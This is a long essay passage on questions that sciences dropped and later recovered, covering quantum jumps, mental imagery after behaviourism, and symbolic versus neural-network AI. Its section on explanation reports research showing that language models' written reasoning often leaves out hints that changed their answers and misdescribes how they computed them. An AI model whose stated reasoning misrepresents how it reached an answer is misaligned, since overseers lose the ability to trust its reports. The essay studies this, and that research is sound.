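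*Schrodinger Was Right!* (2026) says that the experiment seems to have refuted the classic quantum jump. The experiment counts against the idea that jumps are instantaneous, at least in this system, but it does not bring back determinism. Minev and colleagues describe the predictable part as "an island of predictability in a sea of uncertainty". The jumps began at random, and a click could still interrupt one under way. At the halfway point, only about half of them would have gone on to completion.

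The experimenters reconstructed the smooth change from 6.8 million runs, each of which ended with a measurement that gave one bit of information. They did not watch a single jump from beginning to end. The smooth change was in the quantum state, which they inferred from the record of clicks. *Copenhagen Quantum Mechanics* (2015) explains that updating the state in this way is the standard reduction of the state after a measurement, so a follower of Bohr can accept the whole experiment. Whether a jump is registered also depends on the kind of detector. According to *Quantum Trajectories and Quantum Measurement Theory*, some detectors would register a continuous flow of radiation from an atom and no jump. The experiment's results agreed closely with quantum theory, so they cannot be used to choose between interpretations that make the same predictions.

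### What physicists believe now

The combined views of Bohr and Heisenberg later became known as the Copenhagen interpretation. In 2025 *Nature* asked physicists whether they still held it. The journal e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers who had recently published on quantum mechanics, also invited people at a centenary meeting, and received more than 1,100 replies. *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, Scientific American's reprint of the journal's report, says that the Copenhagen interpretation was the most popular, with 36 per cent. Another 17 per cent preferred interpretations on which the theory describes only information, 15 per cent chose Everett's many worlds and 7 per cent chose Bohm's theory. Only 24 per cent thought their preferred interpretation was correct.

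One survey question, close to the one Lorentz had asked, was whether an unobserved electron passes through both slits. Of those who replied, 31 per cent said yes, 14 per cent said no and 48 per cent called the question meaningless, as Bohr would have. Yet 86 per cent thought it worthwhile to look for a physical or intuitive interpretation of the mathematics. Physicists again treat what happens between measurements as a legitimate question, but they don't require every theory to answer it, as they once did.

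The results should be read with some caution because only about 7 per cent of those invited replied, and people with strong opinions about interpretation may have been more likely to do so. Age does not seem to explain the disagreement. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) broke the answers down by career stage and found a range of views in every generation. Specialization matters more. Among respondents who had done research on the foundations or philosophy of quantum physics, only 20 per cent chose the Copenhagen interpretation, compared with almost half of the experimental physicists.

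### Did the Copenhagen view win by accident?

The American physicist and philosopher James Cushing argued in a 1994 book that physicists might have adopted a deterministic theory like Bohm's if events in the 1920s had happened in a different order. Bohm's theory and ordinary quantum mechanics make the same predictions, so experiments could not have decided between them. Nikolić (2008) agrees. In *Would Bohr be born if Bohm were born before Born?*, he imagines someone proposing a theory like Bohm's before Born publishes his probability rule, and thinks it would probably still dominate today.

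The Solvay proceedings make this less likely than it sounds. De Broglie presented his theory before most physicists had accepted the Copenhagen view, and the people best able to judge it discussed it at length. Some of their reasons to hesitate, such as the theory's trouble with relativity, did not depend on which theory came first. Einstein, who wanted determinism as much as anyone, told Born in 1952 that Bohm's way seemed "too cheap" to him. Cushing suggested that Einstein would have given up locality if he had known of Bell's theorem in the 1920s, but this can't be tested. *Science and exile*, a history of how physicists received Bohm's theory, concludes that whether things could have gone differently is "beyond historical investigation".

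Cushing's claim is stronger if it is about the question rather than the theory. Physicists could reasonably prefer Bohr's approach in 1927, since it was easier to use and de Broglie had not answered all his critics. They had much weaker reasons for treating the search for alternatives as pointless. Many relied on von Neumann's proof, which had a gap that Hermann identified within three years. *Science and exile* also finds that the dominance of the Copenhagen school and the low status of work on foundations kept people out of the subject.

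Dropping this question delayed a discovery. The algebra behind the CHSH inequality takes a few lines, and physicists had the quantum prediction to compare it with by the early 1930s. Nobody compared the two until more than thirty years later, when Bell took seriously a theory that most of his colleagues had dismissed.

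## Mental images before and after behaviourism

Bohr and Heisenberg argued that some of the old questions about atoms had no meaning. American psychologists stopped studying mental images for the more practical reason that researchers in different laboratories could not agree on what people observe in their own minds.

People who try to remember how many windows their home has often say that they picture the rooms one by one and count. Psychologists call this mental imagery. Many philosophers held that people think mostly in images, and the founders of experimental psychology agreed. But Wilhelm Wundt, who set up the first psychological research laboratory, at Leipzig, in the 1870s, did few experiments relevant to this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Founders of Experimental Psychology*, he allowed introspection (observing one's own mind) only under strict controls.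 A person in his laboratory might say when a sensation began or which of two tones was higher, and most of Wundt's data were response times and sensory thresholds.

### The dispute over imageless thought

Soon after 1900, psychologists at Würzburg under Wundt's former student Oswald Külpe began to ask for much fuller reports. They gave people a task, such as judging which of two weights was heavier, and then had them describe everything that had passed through their minds. People reported sensations and images, but often none that made up the judgement itself. The Würzburg group concluded that some thoughts contain no images.

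Edward Titchener, another former student of Wundt's, rejected this conclusion. He thought the Würzburg observers had overlooked the faint images and bodily sensations that his own trained observers at Cornell University reported.

Neither side could prove its case, because no third person could inspect an observer's thoughts. An observer who reported no image may have missed a faint one. If an observer did report an image, the effort of looking for it may have produced it, or it may have carried the thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* adds that contemporaries noticed how well each laboratory's results fitted its director's preconceptions.

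The observers may have disagreed less than their directors did. According to *Imageless Thought* (2006), the psychologists Russell Hurlburt and Christy Monson argued in 1993 that the usual story of the controversy needs revision because the introspecting subjects had agreed. Hurlburt had a stake in this, since his own method depends on introspection. His subjects carry a beeper and note what is in their minds when it sounds. Some report a definite thought with no words or images, an experience that *Unsymbolized thinking* (Hurlburt and Akhter, 2008) treats as a subject for research in its own right.

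### Watson excludes images

John B. Watson, an American psychologist who experimented on animals, used the controversy as evidence that psychology had gone wrong. Watson (1913) proposed in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it* that psychologists should aim to predict and control behaviour and stop treating consciousness as something to observe. He argued that when physicists in two laboratories get different results, they look for faults in the apparatus, whereas psychologists blame the observer's training. He expected psychologists to remain divided over such questions in two hundred years if they kept using introspection.

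This argument is about method and does not imply that images don't exist, but Watson doubted that they did. He suggested that thinking consists of slight muscle movements, especially in the muscles used for speech, which would make imagery "a mental luxury" with no function. He said that until a few years earlier he had believed his own images were as clear as what he saw, but that on closer examination he could find none. His introspective report had changed along with his theory, and he had complained of the same kind of unreliability in others.

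The muscle theory later failed a direct test. In 1947 the American anaesthetist Scott Smith let colleagues paralyse him completely with a form of curare. When he could speak again, he said he had been thinking clearly throughout and could report what had happened around him.

The argument about method was stronger, and Watson showed how to apply it to colour vision. A rat can't say whether red and green look different to it, but an experimenter can reward it for going to one light, punish it for going to the other, and then vary the brightness of the lights. If the rat still chooses correctly, it must be responding to the wavelength. Watson thought the same procedure would work for a person who insists that two lights look identical but may be able to learn to tell them apart.

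Most of the gains John B. Watson listed for behaviourism in 1913 were forecasts, but later behaviourists did produce results that other laboratories could repeat. B. F. Skinner, for example, found that animals rewarded after an unpredictable number of responses respond quickly and continue long after the rewards stop. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Joseph Wolpe used principles of learning to treat phobias by having patients relax while they imagined what frightened them. His treatment relied on mental images, which many behaviourists kept out of their theories.

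Watson admitted that the behavioural methods of his day could not deal with imagination or reasoning, and recommended setting these subjects aside for a time. He wrote that "Problems which are now laid aside will again become imperative" once methods had improved. By his own account, psychologists were postponing these questions and had not shown them to be bad ones.

Interest in mental images also declined for reasons other than behaviourism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *European Responses*, some German psychologists responded to the same controversy by studying personality instead. The Gestalt psychologists went on studying conscious experience, but they worked almost entirely on perception. German psychologists therefore did not take over the question when Americans dropped it.

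### The mental-rotation experiment

Images came back into psychology partly through practical problems. In the 1950s researchers studied people who had to watch monotonous scenes for hours, such as radar operators and jet pilots. Subjects in laboratory versions of these conditions reported vivid images they had not tried to form, and the risk of accidents made the reports hard to ignore. In the 1960s Allan Paivio and others showed that people remember words much better when they form images of what the words stand for. Experimenters could count the remembered words instead of relying on people's descriptions of their images. But such counts reveal little about what people can do with an image.

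Shepard and Metzler (1971) studied this experimentally in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*. They showed each of eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings over eight to ten one-hour sessions. Every drawing showed ten cubes joined face to face into an arm with three right-angled bends. The subjects pulled a right-hand lever if the two drawings showed the same shape and a left-hand lever if the shapes differed. They tried to answer quickly with few mistakes, and a timer ran from when the drawings appeared until they pulled a lever.

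In half the pairs, the shapes were the same but their orientations differed by 0° to 180°, in steps of 20°. In the other half, one object was a rotated mirror image of the other, so no rotation could make them match. Because mirror images have the same parts, subjects could not simply look for a feature that only one object had.

Some matching pairs differed by a turn in the plane of the page, like turning a photograph on a table. The others differed by a turn in depth, which changes the drawing itself because some edges become shorter and different faces come into view.

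Subjects made errors on only 3.2 per cent of trials. For matching pairs, they took about 1 second when the orientations were the same, and the time increased in a straight line to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180°, depending on the person. Shepard and Metzler checked the line for each subject and each kind of rotation, and in none of these 16 cases did they find a significant curve. They estimated the average speed of rotation at roughly 60° per second, which gives

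response time ≈ 1 second + angle/(60° per second),

or 2.5 seconds for a quarter turn. By their own figures, this is closer to the speed of the fastest subjects than to the average, because someone who needs 6 seconds at 180° is turning the object at only 36° per second. The speed also depends on the task. In the rotation task reported in *Varieties of imagery and perception*, people took 2.44 seconds at 90° and 2.63 seconds at 135°, which implies about 240° per second, although the difference only bordered on statistical significance.

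Subjects took no longer to imagine turning an object in depth than in the plane of the page. This fits better with imagining a solid object than a flat picture, since turning a flat picture never reveals a new side of the object.

### Testing images without trusting reports

All eight subjects said they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other, and that they could not do this faster than a certain speed. A Würzburg psychologist would have treated these reports as the data, but Shepard and Metzler treated them as a hypothesis that predicts response times. If people turn an image at a steady speed, the response time must increase in proportion to the angle. If they instead list each object's features and compare the lists, a difference of 160° should take about as long as one of 20°.

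Each answer was also right or wrong regardless of what the subjects believed about their own minds. Another laboratory could repeat the experiment with people untrained in introspection, and nobody could blame different results on their lack of training.

Watson could hardly have objected to the procedure, since he allowed human subjects to answer in words or by adjusting an instrument. Psychologists had been timing responses since Wundt, but they had lacked a task for which a theory about images predicted a particular pattern of times.

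The straight line still had several possible explanations. Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter recorded subjects' eye movements and found that people looked back and forth between the drawings more often when the angle was larger, so the extra time might come from these glances. But this does not explain an earlier experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Rotation*. In 1973, Lynn Cooper and Shepard showed people a single tilted letter and asked whether it was normal or reversed. Even with no second picture to look at, people took longer when the letter was further from upright, though the increase was less regular. Other experimenters found the effect in people blind from birth, who presumably imagine how objects feel, so what people rotate in these tasks need not be visual.

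### Pictures or descriptions

In 1973 the Canadian psychologist and philosopher Zenon Pylyshyn objected that psychologists were treating the experience of seeing a picture in the mind as evidence that the mind stores something like a picture. He thought it stores descriptions, more like sentences or lists of facts. Response times that rise in a straight line with the angle of rotation do not rule this out. A mind could store the position of each corner of an object as a list of numbers and recalculate the list in steps of 5°. A turn of 100° would then take twice as long as one of 50°, because it needs twice as many steps, even though the list looks nothing like the object.

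Pylyshyn later added a second objection. People know that real objects take longer to turn through larger angles, and when asked to imagine a rotation, they may use this knowledge to simulate what would happen. The times would then be evidence of what people believe about objects, not of how the mind stores images.

His main opponent was the American psychologist Stephen Kosslyn. In Kosslyn's theory an image is depictive, meaning each part of it represents a part of the object and distances within the image correspond to distances on the object. In 1978 he and his colleagues had people memorize a map of an imaginary island and then mentally shift their attention from one landmark to another. The further apart the landmarks were on the map, the longer this took.

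The second objection also applies to this experiment, because the subjects were told to scan an image. In 1982 Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker ran an experiment without mentioning images. They showed people a few dots, removed them, then showed an arrow and asked whether it pointed to where one of the dots had been. People still took longer when the dot had been further from the arrow. This makes it much less likely that subjects were merely acting out what they thought the experimenter wanted. It does not answer the first objection, since a mind that stored descriptions could also search for the dot in small steps. The psychologist John Anderson had argued in 1978 that no one could ever tell from response times alone whether the mind stores images or descriptions, because a theorist can always pair a different kind of storage with a different process and predict the same times.

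### Brain scans and people without images

Kosslyn then looked for evidence in the brain. The primary visual cortex forms a rough map of what the eyes see, in which neighbouring points of the scene activate neighbouring points of the cortex. In 1995 his group scanned people while they imagined objects at different sizes with their eyes closed. Larger images activated parts of the map that also respond to larger objects.

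*Vivid imagery is reported faster than weak imagery* overstates the evidence when it cites later scanning studies as having confirmed that imagery is depictive. Some patients with severe damage to the primary visual cortex still describe vivid images. A 2021 analysis that pooled many scanning studies found some consistent activity during imagery in higher visual areas, but none in the primary visual cortex. The scans do show that imagining and seeing use some of the same parts of the brain, which a theory of stored descriptions did not predict.

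More recent evidence comes from people with aphantasia, who cannot form visual images at will. Francis Galton came across such people in 1880, but psychologists hardly studied them until the British neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues named the condition in 2015. *Living and learning with a blind mind’s eye* puts them at about 2 to 5 per cent of the population.

Many people with aphantasia do well on tasks that seem to require images. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* describes an experiment in which people had to decide from memory, for example, whether a beaver or a fox is longer. Those with aphantasia were as accurate as others but slower, except on questions about spatial layout. They may form images without being aware of them or use a different strategy.

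In 2024 Lachlan Kay, Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson gave people with aphantasia a rotation task with block figures like those used in 1971. The participants with aphantasia were slower than other people but made fewer mistakes, and their response times also rose linearly with the angle of rotation. They tended to say that they had reasoned about the object's parts rather than rotating the whole. If these reports are right, the linear increase that made mental rotation famous is not by itself evidence of a visual image.

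A 2025 study by Pearson, Ming Meng and colleagues makes unconscious images harder to dismiss. They used activity in the primary visual cortex to identify, better than chance, which pattern people with aphantasia were trying to imagine. But this activity did not resemble the activity recorded when the same people looked at the patterns, whereas in people with ordinary imagery the two were alike. Activity in the primary visual cortex therefore does not guarantee that a person experiences an image, and it is unclear whether such activity should count as an image.

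Psychologists still disagree about what a mental image is, but they can now do experiments that make some answers less plausible. They have also had to go back to introspection to some extent, because they identify people with aphantasia mainly by asking them how vivid their images are.

### Was there a behaviourist revolution?

In 1971 David Palermo argued that Kuhn's scheme fitted the fall of Wundt's psychology and the rise of behaviourism. According to Dooley's *Kuhn and Psychology*, this started a long, bad-tempered exchange in the journal *Science Studies*. The fullest case against Palermo's view is Leahey's *The Mythical Revolutions of American Psychology* (1992), which denies that psychology had a revolution either when behaviourism arose or when cognitive psychology, the study of mental processes such as memory and attention, displaced it.

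Leahey argues that introspective psychology was never a paradigm, because Wundt, William James and Titchener disagreed about how to introspect and what could explain the results. American psychologists had also been moving towards the study of behaviour for about twenty years before Watson's article. At their association's 1910 meeting, nobody defended the old definition of psychology as the study of consciousness. Behaviourists disagreed too, over whether consciousness belonged in their science and whether theories could refer to unobserved states. Behaviourism did not spread far beyond America. The psychologist George Miller recalled puzzling an Oxford audience in 1963 by attacking it in a talk. He later learned that England had only three behaviourists, none of whom had attended.

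Braat, Engelen and colleagues (2020), in *The Rise and Fall of Behaviorism*, used data on 119,278 papers from 1920 to 1970 to test whether behaviourism dominated American psychology. They grouped the roughly 200 most-cited authors of each decade by how often other papers cited them together. The groups containing the behaviourists never made up more than 28 per cent of these authors, and researchers on intelligence and personality formed a larger group in most decades. Behaviourism's share did not fall in the 1960s. These figures count against the idea that most psychologists were behaviourists. They are weaker evidence about which questions psychologists were willing to ask, because a designer of intelligence tests who never cited a behaviourist might still have thought mental images unfit for science.

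People involved in the revival of imagery described it in dramatic terms. Robert Holt called it "the return of the ostracized" in 1964, and Ulric Neisser called it a paradigm shift in 1972. Leahey replies that psychologists started to talk of revolution only after Kuhn's book made the idea popular, and he quotes one who remembered that everybody carried a copy. The book's influence may explain Neisser's choice of words, but it does not explain why Holt thought that psychologists had excluded imagery. Watson's article supports Holt on that point.

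Leahey is probably right that behaviourism was not a paradigm in Kuhn's sense, since behaviourists never settled their basic disagreements. His claim of continuity also fits the history of imagery, because Shepard and Metzler kept the behaviourists' demand for evidence that anyone could check. If Leahey is right, the neglect of images was not a Kuhn loss in the strict sense. Psychologists still dropped the question for about half a century, then recovered it when they began to test answers to it.

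Behaviourism also survived its supposed defeat. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Skinner's version has grown since the 1950s, and its followers and other psychologists seldom cite one another. This looks more like a field dividing into specialties, which Kuhn described in his later work, than like one paradigm replacing another.

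## Questions dropped and recovered between symbolic and neural-network AI

The cognitive psychologists who revived the study of mental images after behaviourism often compared the mind to a computer program. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed since the 1950s about what kind of machine could do what a mind does.

In symbolic AI, a programmer writes facts and rules in a form that a computer can manipulate. A symbolic junk-mail filter might contain the rule "if the sender is unknown and the message asks for a password, mark it as junk". A neural network instead consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. The simplest kind of unit multiplies each incoming signal by its weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. To train a network as a junk-mail filter, engineers show it thousands of sorted messages and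 adjust the weights when it makes mistakes.

Both approaches were under way by the late 1950s. Symbolic AI dominated from the late 1960s, and neural networks revived in the mid-1980s. Neural networks have been the main method in AI since about 2012, when one won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

### What one layer can represent

The best-known early network was the perceptron, developed by the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes a version with a grid of 400 input units, 512 "association units" that each received signals from at most 40 input units, and 8 output units. Training changed only the weights on the connections to the output units.

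In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines cannot do. The simplest example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose that a single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ could compute it, switching on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ. The four possible inputs require

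0 ≤ θ, w₁ > θ, w₂ > θ, w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth inequality. No weights work, so training cannot find any.

Exclusive-or is the smallest case of parity, the question of whether an odd number of inputs are on. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit receives signals from every input. This requirement defeats the purpose of the design, which is to combine many pieces of local evidence.

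They also studied connectedness, the question of whether a figure is all in one piece. For perceptrons whose association units each see only a small patch, they used four long figures that differ only at the ends. The first is in two pieces. Changing either end joins the pieces, but changing both leaves the figure in two pieces again. No unit sees both ends, so the changes add separate amounts, a and b, to the first figure's total, s. If a positive total means "connected", the perceptron needs

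s ≤ 0, s + a > 0, s + b > 0, s + a + b ≤ 0.

With θ = −s, these are the same four inequalities as before. An ordinary computer program can decide parity and connectedness with very little memory.

A network with a second layer can compute exclusive-or. A hidden unit between the inputs and the output switches on only when both inputs are on, and sends −2 to the output unit. The output unit's total input is then 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the four cases, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answers. Researchers knew this in the 1960s, but they had no good method for training the earlier layers, a problem Rosenblatt himself listed in 1962. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that extending perceptrons to several layers would be sterile, and they called for research to test it.

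Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, or which of the two patterns on the cover of *Perceptrons* is connected. This is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but it is less help to an engineer who needs the right answer.

### How far the book caused the decline

Minsky told an interviewer in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969 and that *Perceptrons*, his book with Seymour Papert, had put an end to such work. Olazaran, who interviewed many of the participants, found that the decline began earlier. Two of the three main groups had left the field before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved on to telephone systems and antennas by the mid-1960s. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for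 its network machine in 1966 and then built Shakey, a mobile robot controlled by symbolic programs.

Rosenblatt stayed with neural networks and planned a perceptron called Tobermory that would see, hear and speak, but he could not raise the money for it. His main supporter, the US Office of Naval Research, could offer around $40,000 or $50,000. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) could spend millions but favoured symbolic AI. A naval research official told Olazaran that Rosenblatt was failing to attract larger grants well before 1969. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

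Minsky and Papert influenced events before they published. Minsky had argued against perceptrons since the late 1950s, and one of his students joined the Stanford Research Institute group as it changed direction. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) mocked the standard history as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky are sent to kill Snow White so that her sister can keep the money of "Lord DARPA". But he admitted that some hostility lay behind their research, and that they had thought misleading work on networks was wasting funds.

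Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that people came to read Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* as a refutation of all neural networks because symbolic AI had become an established institution. He is right that the theorems did not justify this reading, but he gives too little weight to the failure of all three groups, documented in his own thesis, to train a network with several adjustable layers. They would have had this problem without the book. It was a late and secondary cause of the decline in neural-network research, though it probably discouraged people from returning to the subject.

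Some researchers continued to work on networks in the 1970s, often as models of the brain. AI had therefore dropped the question of what larger networks could do, but the question had to some extent relocated to other fields. It returned to AI in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized back-propagation. This method works backwards from an error at the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it, and can train hidden layers if the units respond smoothly instead of switching on and off. By 1989 mathematicians had proved that a large enough network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs.

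The question of connectedness also came back in 2025 work by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal on transformers, the type of network used in language models. They proved that a transformer can decide whether points in a network of links are connected if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If standard conjectures about computation are true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do this for inputs of every length. Minsky and Papert had asked much the same thing about perceptrons, namely how the machine must grow as the problem gets larger.

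### Objections that students no longer hear

Exclusive-or also caused trouble in a field that had largely stopped discussing it. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011) describes customer comments collected by operators at the telephone company AT&T. Dismissive terms such as "Mickey Mouse" were good news for AT&T if they described a competitor and bad news if they described AT&T. A method that gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights cannot capture this, for the reason shown in the four inequalities. Researchers who sorted texts by opinion tended to ignore such words, even though the words express strong opinions.

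Kenneth Church helped to lead computational linguistics from hand-written rules to statistics around 1990. He came to think that his side had won too completely, and argued that students were no longer learning the objections to statistical methods made by Minsky and Papert, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the engineer John Pierce. Of three popular textbooks he examined, only one mentioned Minsky and Papert's criticism. Another recommended *Perceptrons* simply as a description of the perceptron algorithm. None mentioned Pierce, whose reports had done much to end American funding for machine translation and speech recognition in the 1960s.

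This supports Kuhn's claim that textbooks hide what a field has given up, but three books are a small sample, and two of them discussed Chomsky's objections. Church suggested that the field swings between theory and data about every twenty years and might return to theory in the 2010s, though he admitted that he had drawn the curve to make a point. Neural networks took over instead. Their hidden layers let them represent the "Mickey Mouse" pattern, which removed one of the forgotten limitations without a return to rules.

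### New combinations of familiar parts

A person who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain abilities of this kind. They held that thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and that mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged.

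In a symbolic system, the rule "from A and B, infer A" applies to any two statements, including new ones. In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized, one unit might stand for "A and B" and another for "A". The first activates the second only because training has strengthened the connection between them, and this training doesn't enable the network to infer "C" from "C and D". They also argued that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences. A computer's memory can be expanded without changing its program, but adding units to a network changes the network itself.

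Rumelhart and James McClelland had doubted that human abilities are unlimited in this way, because people struggle with sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed the difficulty to limited memory. Similarly, a person who knows how to add may need paper for a long sum.

McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* sets out the dilemma that this argument created for network theorists. If they cannot explain why thoughts come in related families, their theory of the mind is inadequate. If they explain it by building a symbol system out of network units, they have no alternative to the symbolic theory. The second half matters only to people who want a theory of the mind, since someone who wants a working translation system needs to know only whether the network handles new combinations.

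Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017) by training networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. Their data set, SCAN, contained about 20,900 commands. When they split the commands at random into training and test sets, the best networks got more than 99 per cent of the test commands right. When the test commands required longer sequences of actions than any in training, the best score was 20.8 per cent. In the hardest test, the networks learned "jump" only on its own but saw other verbs in many combinations. They then got only 1.2 per cent of commands such as "jump twice" right.

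These scores are now out of date, and researchers disputed their meaning at the time. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) found that networks generalized considerably when the test rearranged words they already knew well. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), a different type of network later did better on SCAN, but its mistakes were unsystematic, so it had not fully mastered any of the rules.

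In 2023 Lake and Baroni published a more successful experiment in *Nature*. They gave 25 people 14 examples of an invented language in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations, such as repeating a circle three times. The participants interpreted new instructions correctly 80.7 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a transformer on a long series of such languages. The words' meanings changed with each language, so the transformer had to work them out from the examples. It scored 82.4 per cent on the same task as the participants. The same training method reduced errors to 0.22 per cent or less on three SCAN tests, including the one with "jump", but the network failed every item that required longer sequences than it had seen.

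That last failure did not reflect a general limit of networks. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google had already prompted a large language model to break each SCAN command into simpler ones and solve them in order. With 14 worked examples, it scored at least 99 per cent on every version of the test, including the long sequences.

More recent tests are harder. In ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2025, the solver must infer rules from a few pairs of coloured grids, and must often combine several rules. AI systems at first scored below 10 per cent, while people averaged about 60. In February 2026 Google reported that its Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6 per cent, which the foundation had verified. It is less clear how new the puzzles were to the system. The foundation had earlier noticed Gemini 3 using the test's number-to-colour code in one attempt, although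 the prompt had not mentioned that code.

In 2025 Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug trained ordinary networks on artificial tasks built from a set of components and held some combinations back, which gave them more control over what was new to the networks. Performance on the unseen combinations improved with more data and larger networks, provided that the training tasks covered the components well enough. When a network succeeded, the researchers could identify a task's components with a simple calculation on the network's internal activity. This weakens Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, because the networks acquired something like separable parts through training, without a built-in symbol system.

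Neural networks have recovered much of the ability to handle new combinations of familiar words, but not the guarantee that came with explicit rules. If a programmer defines "twice" correctly in a symbolic system, it works for every verb in the system. With a network, researchers have to rely on tests, and success on one set of combinations does not prove that the network will handle others.

### How a system explains its answer

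MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, identified the likely bacteria in serious infections and recommended antibiotics. It used several hundred rules. One was that if an organism is gram-positive (a result of a standard staining test), round and grows in chains, there is evidence of strength 0.7 that it is a streptococcus. A doctor could type "WHY" to see the rule behind a question from MYCIN, or "HOW" to list the rules behind a conclusion. The list was accurate because MYCIN had used those rules to reach the conclusion.

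MYCIN combined this openness with advice that compared well with that of specialists. In a study published in 1979, outside specialists rated 65 per cent of its prescriptions for meningitis patients acceptable. They also judged prescriptions by five Stanford specialists, none of whom scored higher than 62.5 per cent.

But MYCIN could not justify its rules. William Clancey, who worked on the project, gave the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug discolours growing teeth, but the program did not contain this fact. Joseph Weizenbaum, whom Church quotes, complained more broadly in 1976 that most AI programs, including his own conversation program ELIZA, were collections of tricks that seemed to work. He thought that when a program rests on a well-established theory, people can use the theory to diagnose the program's failures.

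A modern neural network provides even less explanation for its answers. An engineer can print every multiplication used to produce an answer, but the list has billions of entries, and a doctor could not recognize any of them as a medical reason.

Interpretability researchers try to translate this activity into terms people can understand. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity representing Texas and then Austin. When they replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had used Texas as an intermediate step. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

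Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning reads like MYCIN's list of rules, but the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. When Lindsey's group asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Inside the network, however, one pathway had estimated the total while another worked out the last digit.

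In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, added hints to questions to test whether models' written reasoning would mention them. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning 25 per cent of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent of the time. Both models are now old. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reported that on easy questions, researchers could often read a model's final answer from its internal activity long before the written reasoning revealed it. On harder questions, the written reasoning followed the internal activity more closely, so it may be more informative on the questions where people most need it.

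Of the three questions, this is the clearest case of a lost answer. Builders of expert systems had an accepted way to show how a program reached its conclusion, and the networks that replaced these programs in many uses had nothing comparable at the time. Symbolic programs were never good at tasks such as recognizing faces, so no explanation was lost there. Interpretability research has restored part of what MYCIN provided, but only for some answers and with a great deal of work. Language models can write out reasoning for almost any answer, but it is a less reliable record of how they reached that answer.

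### Revolutions, fashion or funding?

In *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, Church and Liberman (2021) describe changing "fashions" in their field. The word fits the 1960s swing between symbolic and neural-network AI fairly well. Neither approach had solved enough problems to count as a paradigm, and people moved from one to the other within a few years, when money ran out or a more promising project came along. But network researchers had also reached a technical dead end, so fashion and funding do not fully explain the swing.

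The change after 2012 was more like a revolution. Neural networks solved problems in vision and speech that symbolic methods had failed to solve for decades, and researchers changed what they expected of a good system. They often accepted high accuracy on unseen examples as enough, even if nobody could explain an individual answer. Nineteenth-century chemists had similarly stopped expecting a theory to explain why metals are alike.

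However, symbolic and neural-network AI can be used together, unlike phlogiston and oxygen chemistry. In 1988 Teuvo Kohonen described a speech recognizer in which a network identified the sounds and symbolic rules processed its output, and language models today write and run ordinary programs. The shift to neural networks revolutionized the field's standards, but engineers could keep using symbolic methods wherever they still needed readable rules.

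## Which losses were real, and how questions came back

Nineteenth-century chemists stopped asking why metals are alike, and physicists later found a good answer. Eighteenth-century physicists stopped asking which particles push a stone to the ground, a question that has no answer because it wrongly assumes that particles do this. The chemists' question assumed only that metals are alike, which is true. Watching the researchers would not have revealed this difference, because both groups no longer felt obliged to answer.

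### What a why-question assumes

Anyone who asks "Who was President of the United States in 1978?" assumes that the country had exactly one president that year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, the logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel call this a presupposition, a statement that must be true for the question to have a true answer. If the presupposition is false, the best reply is to correct it.

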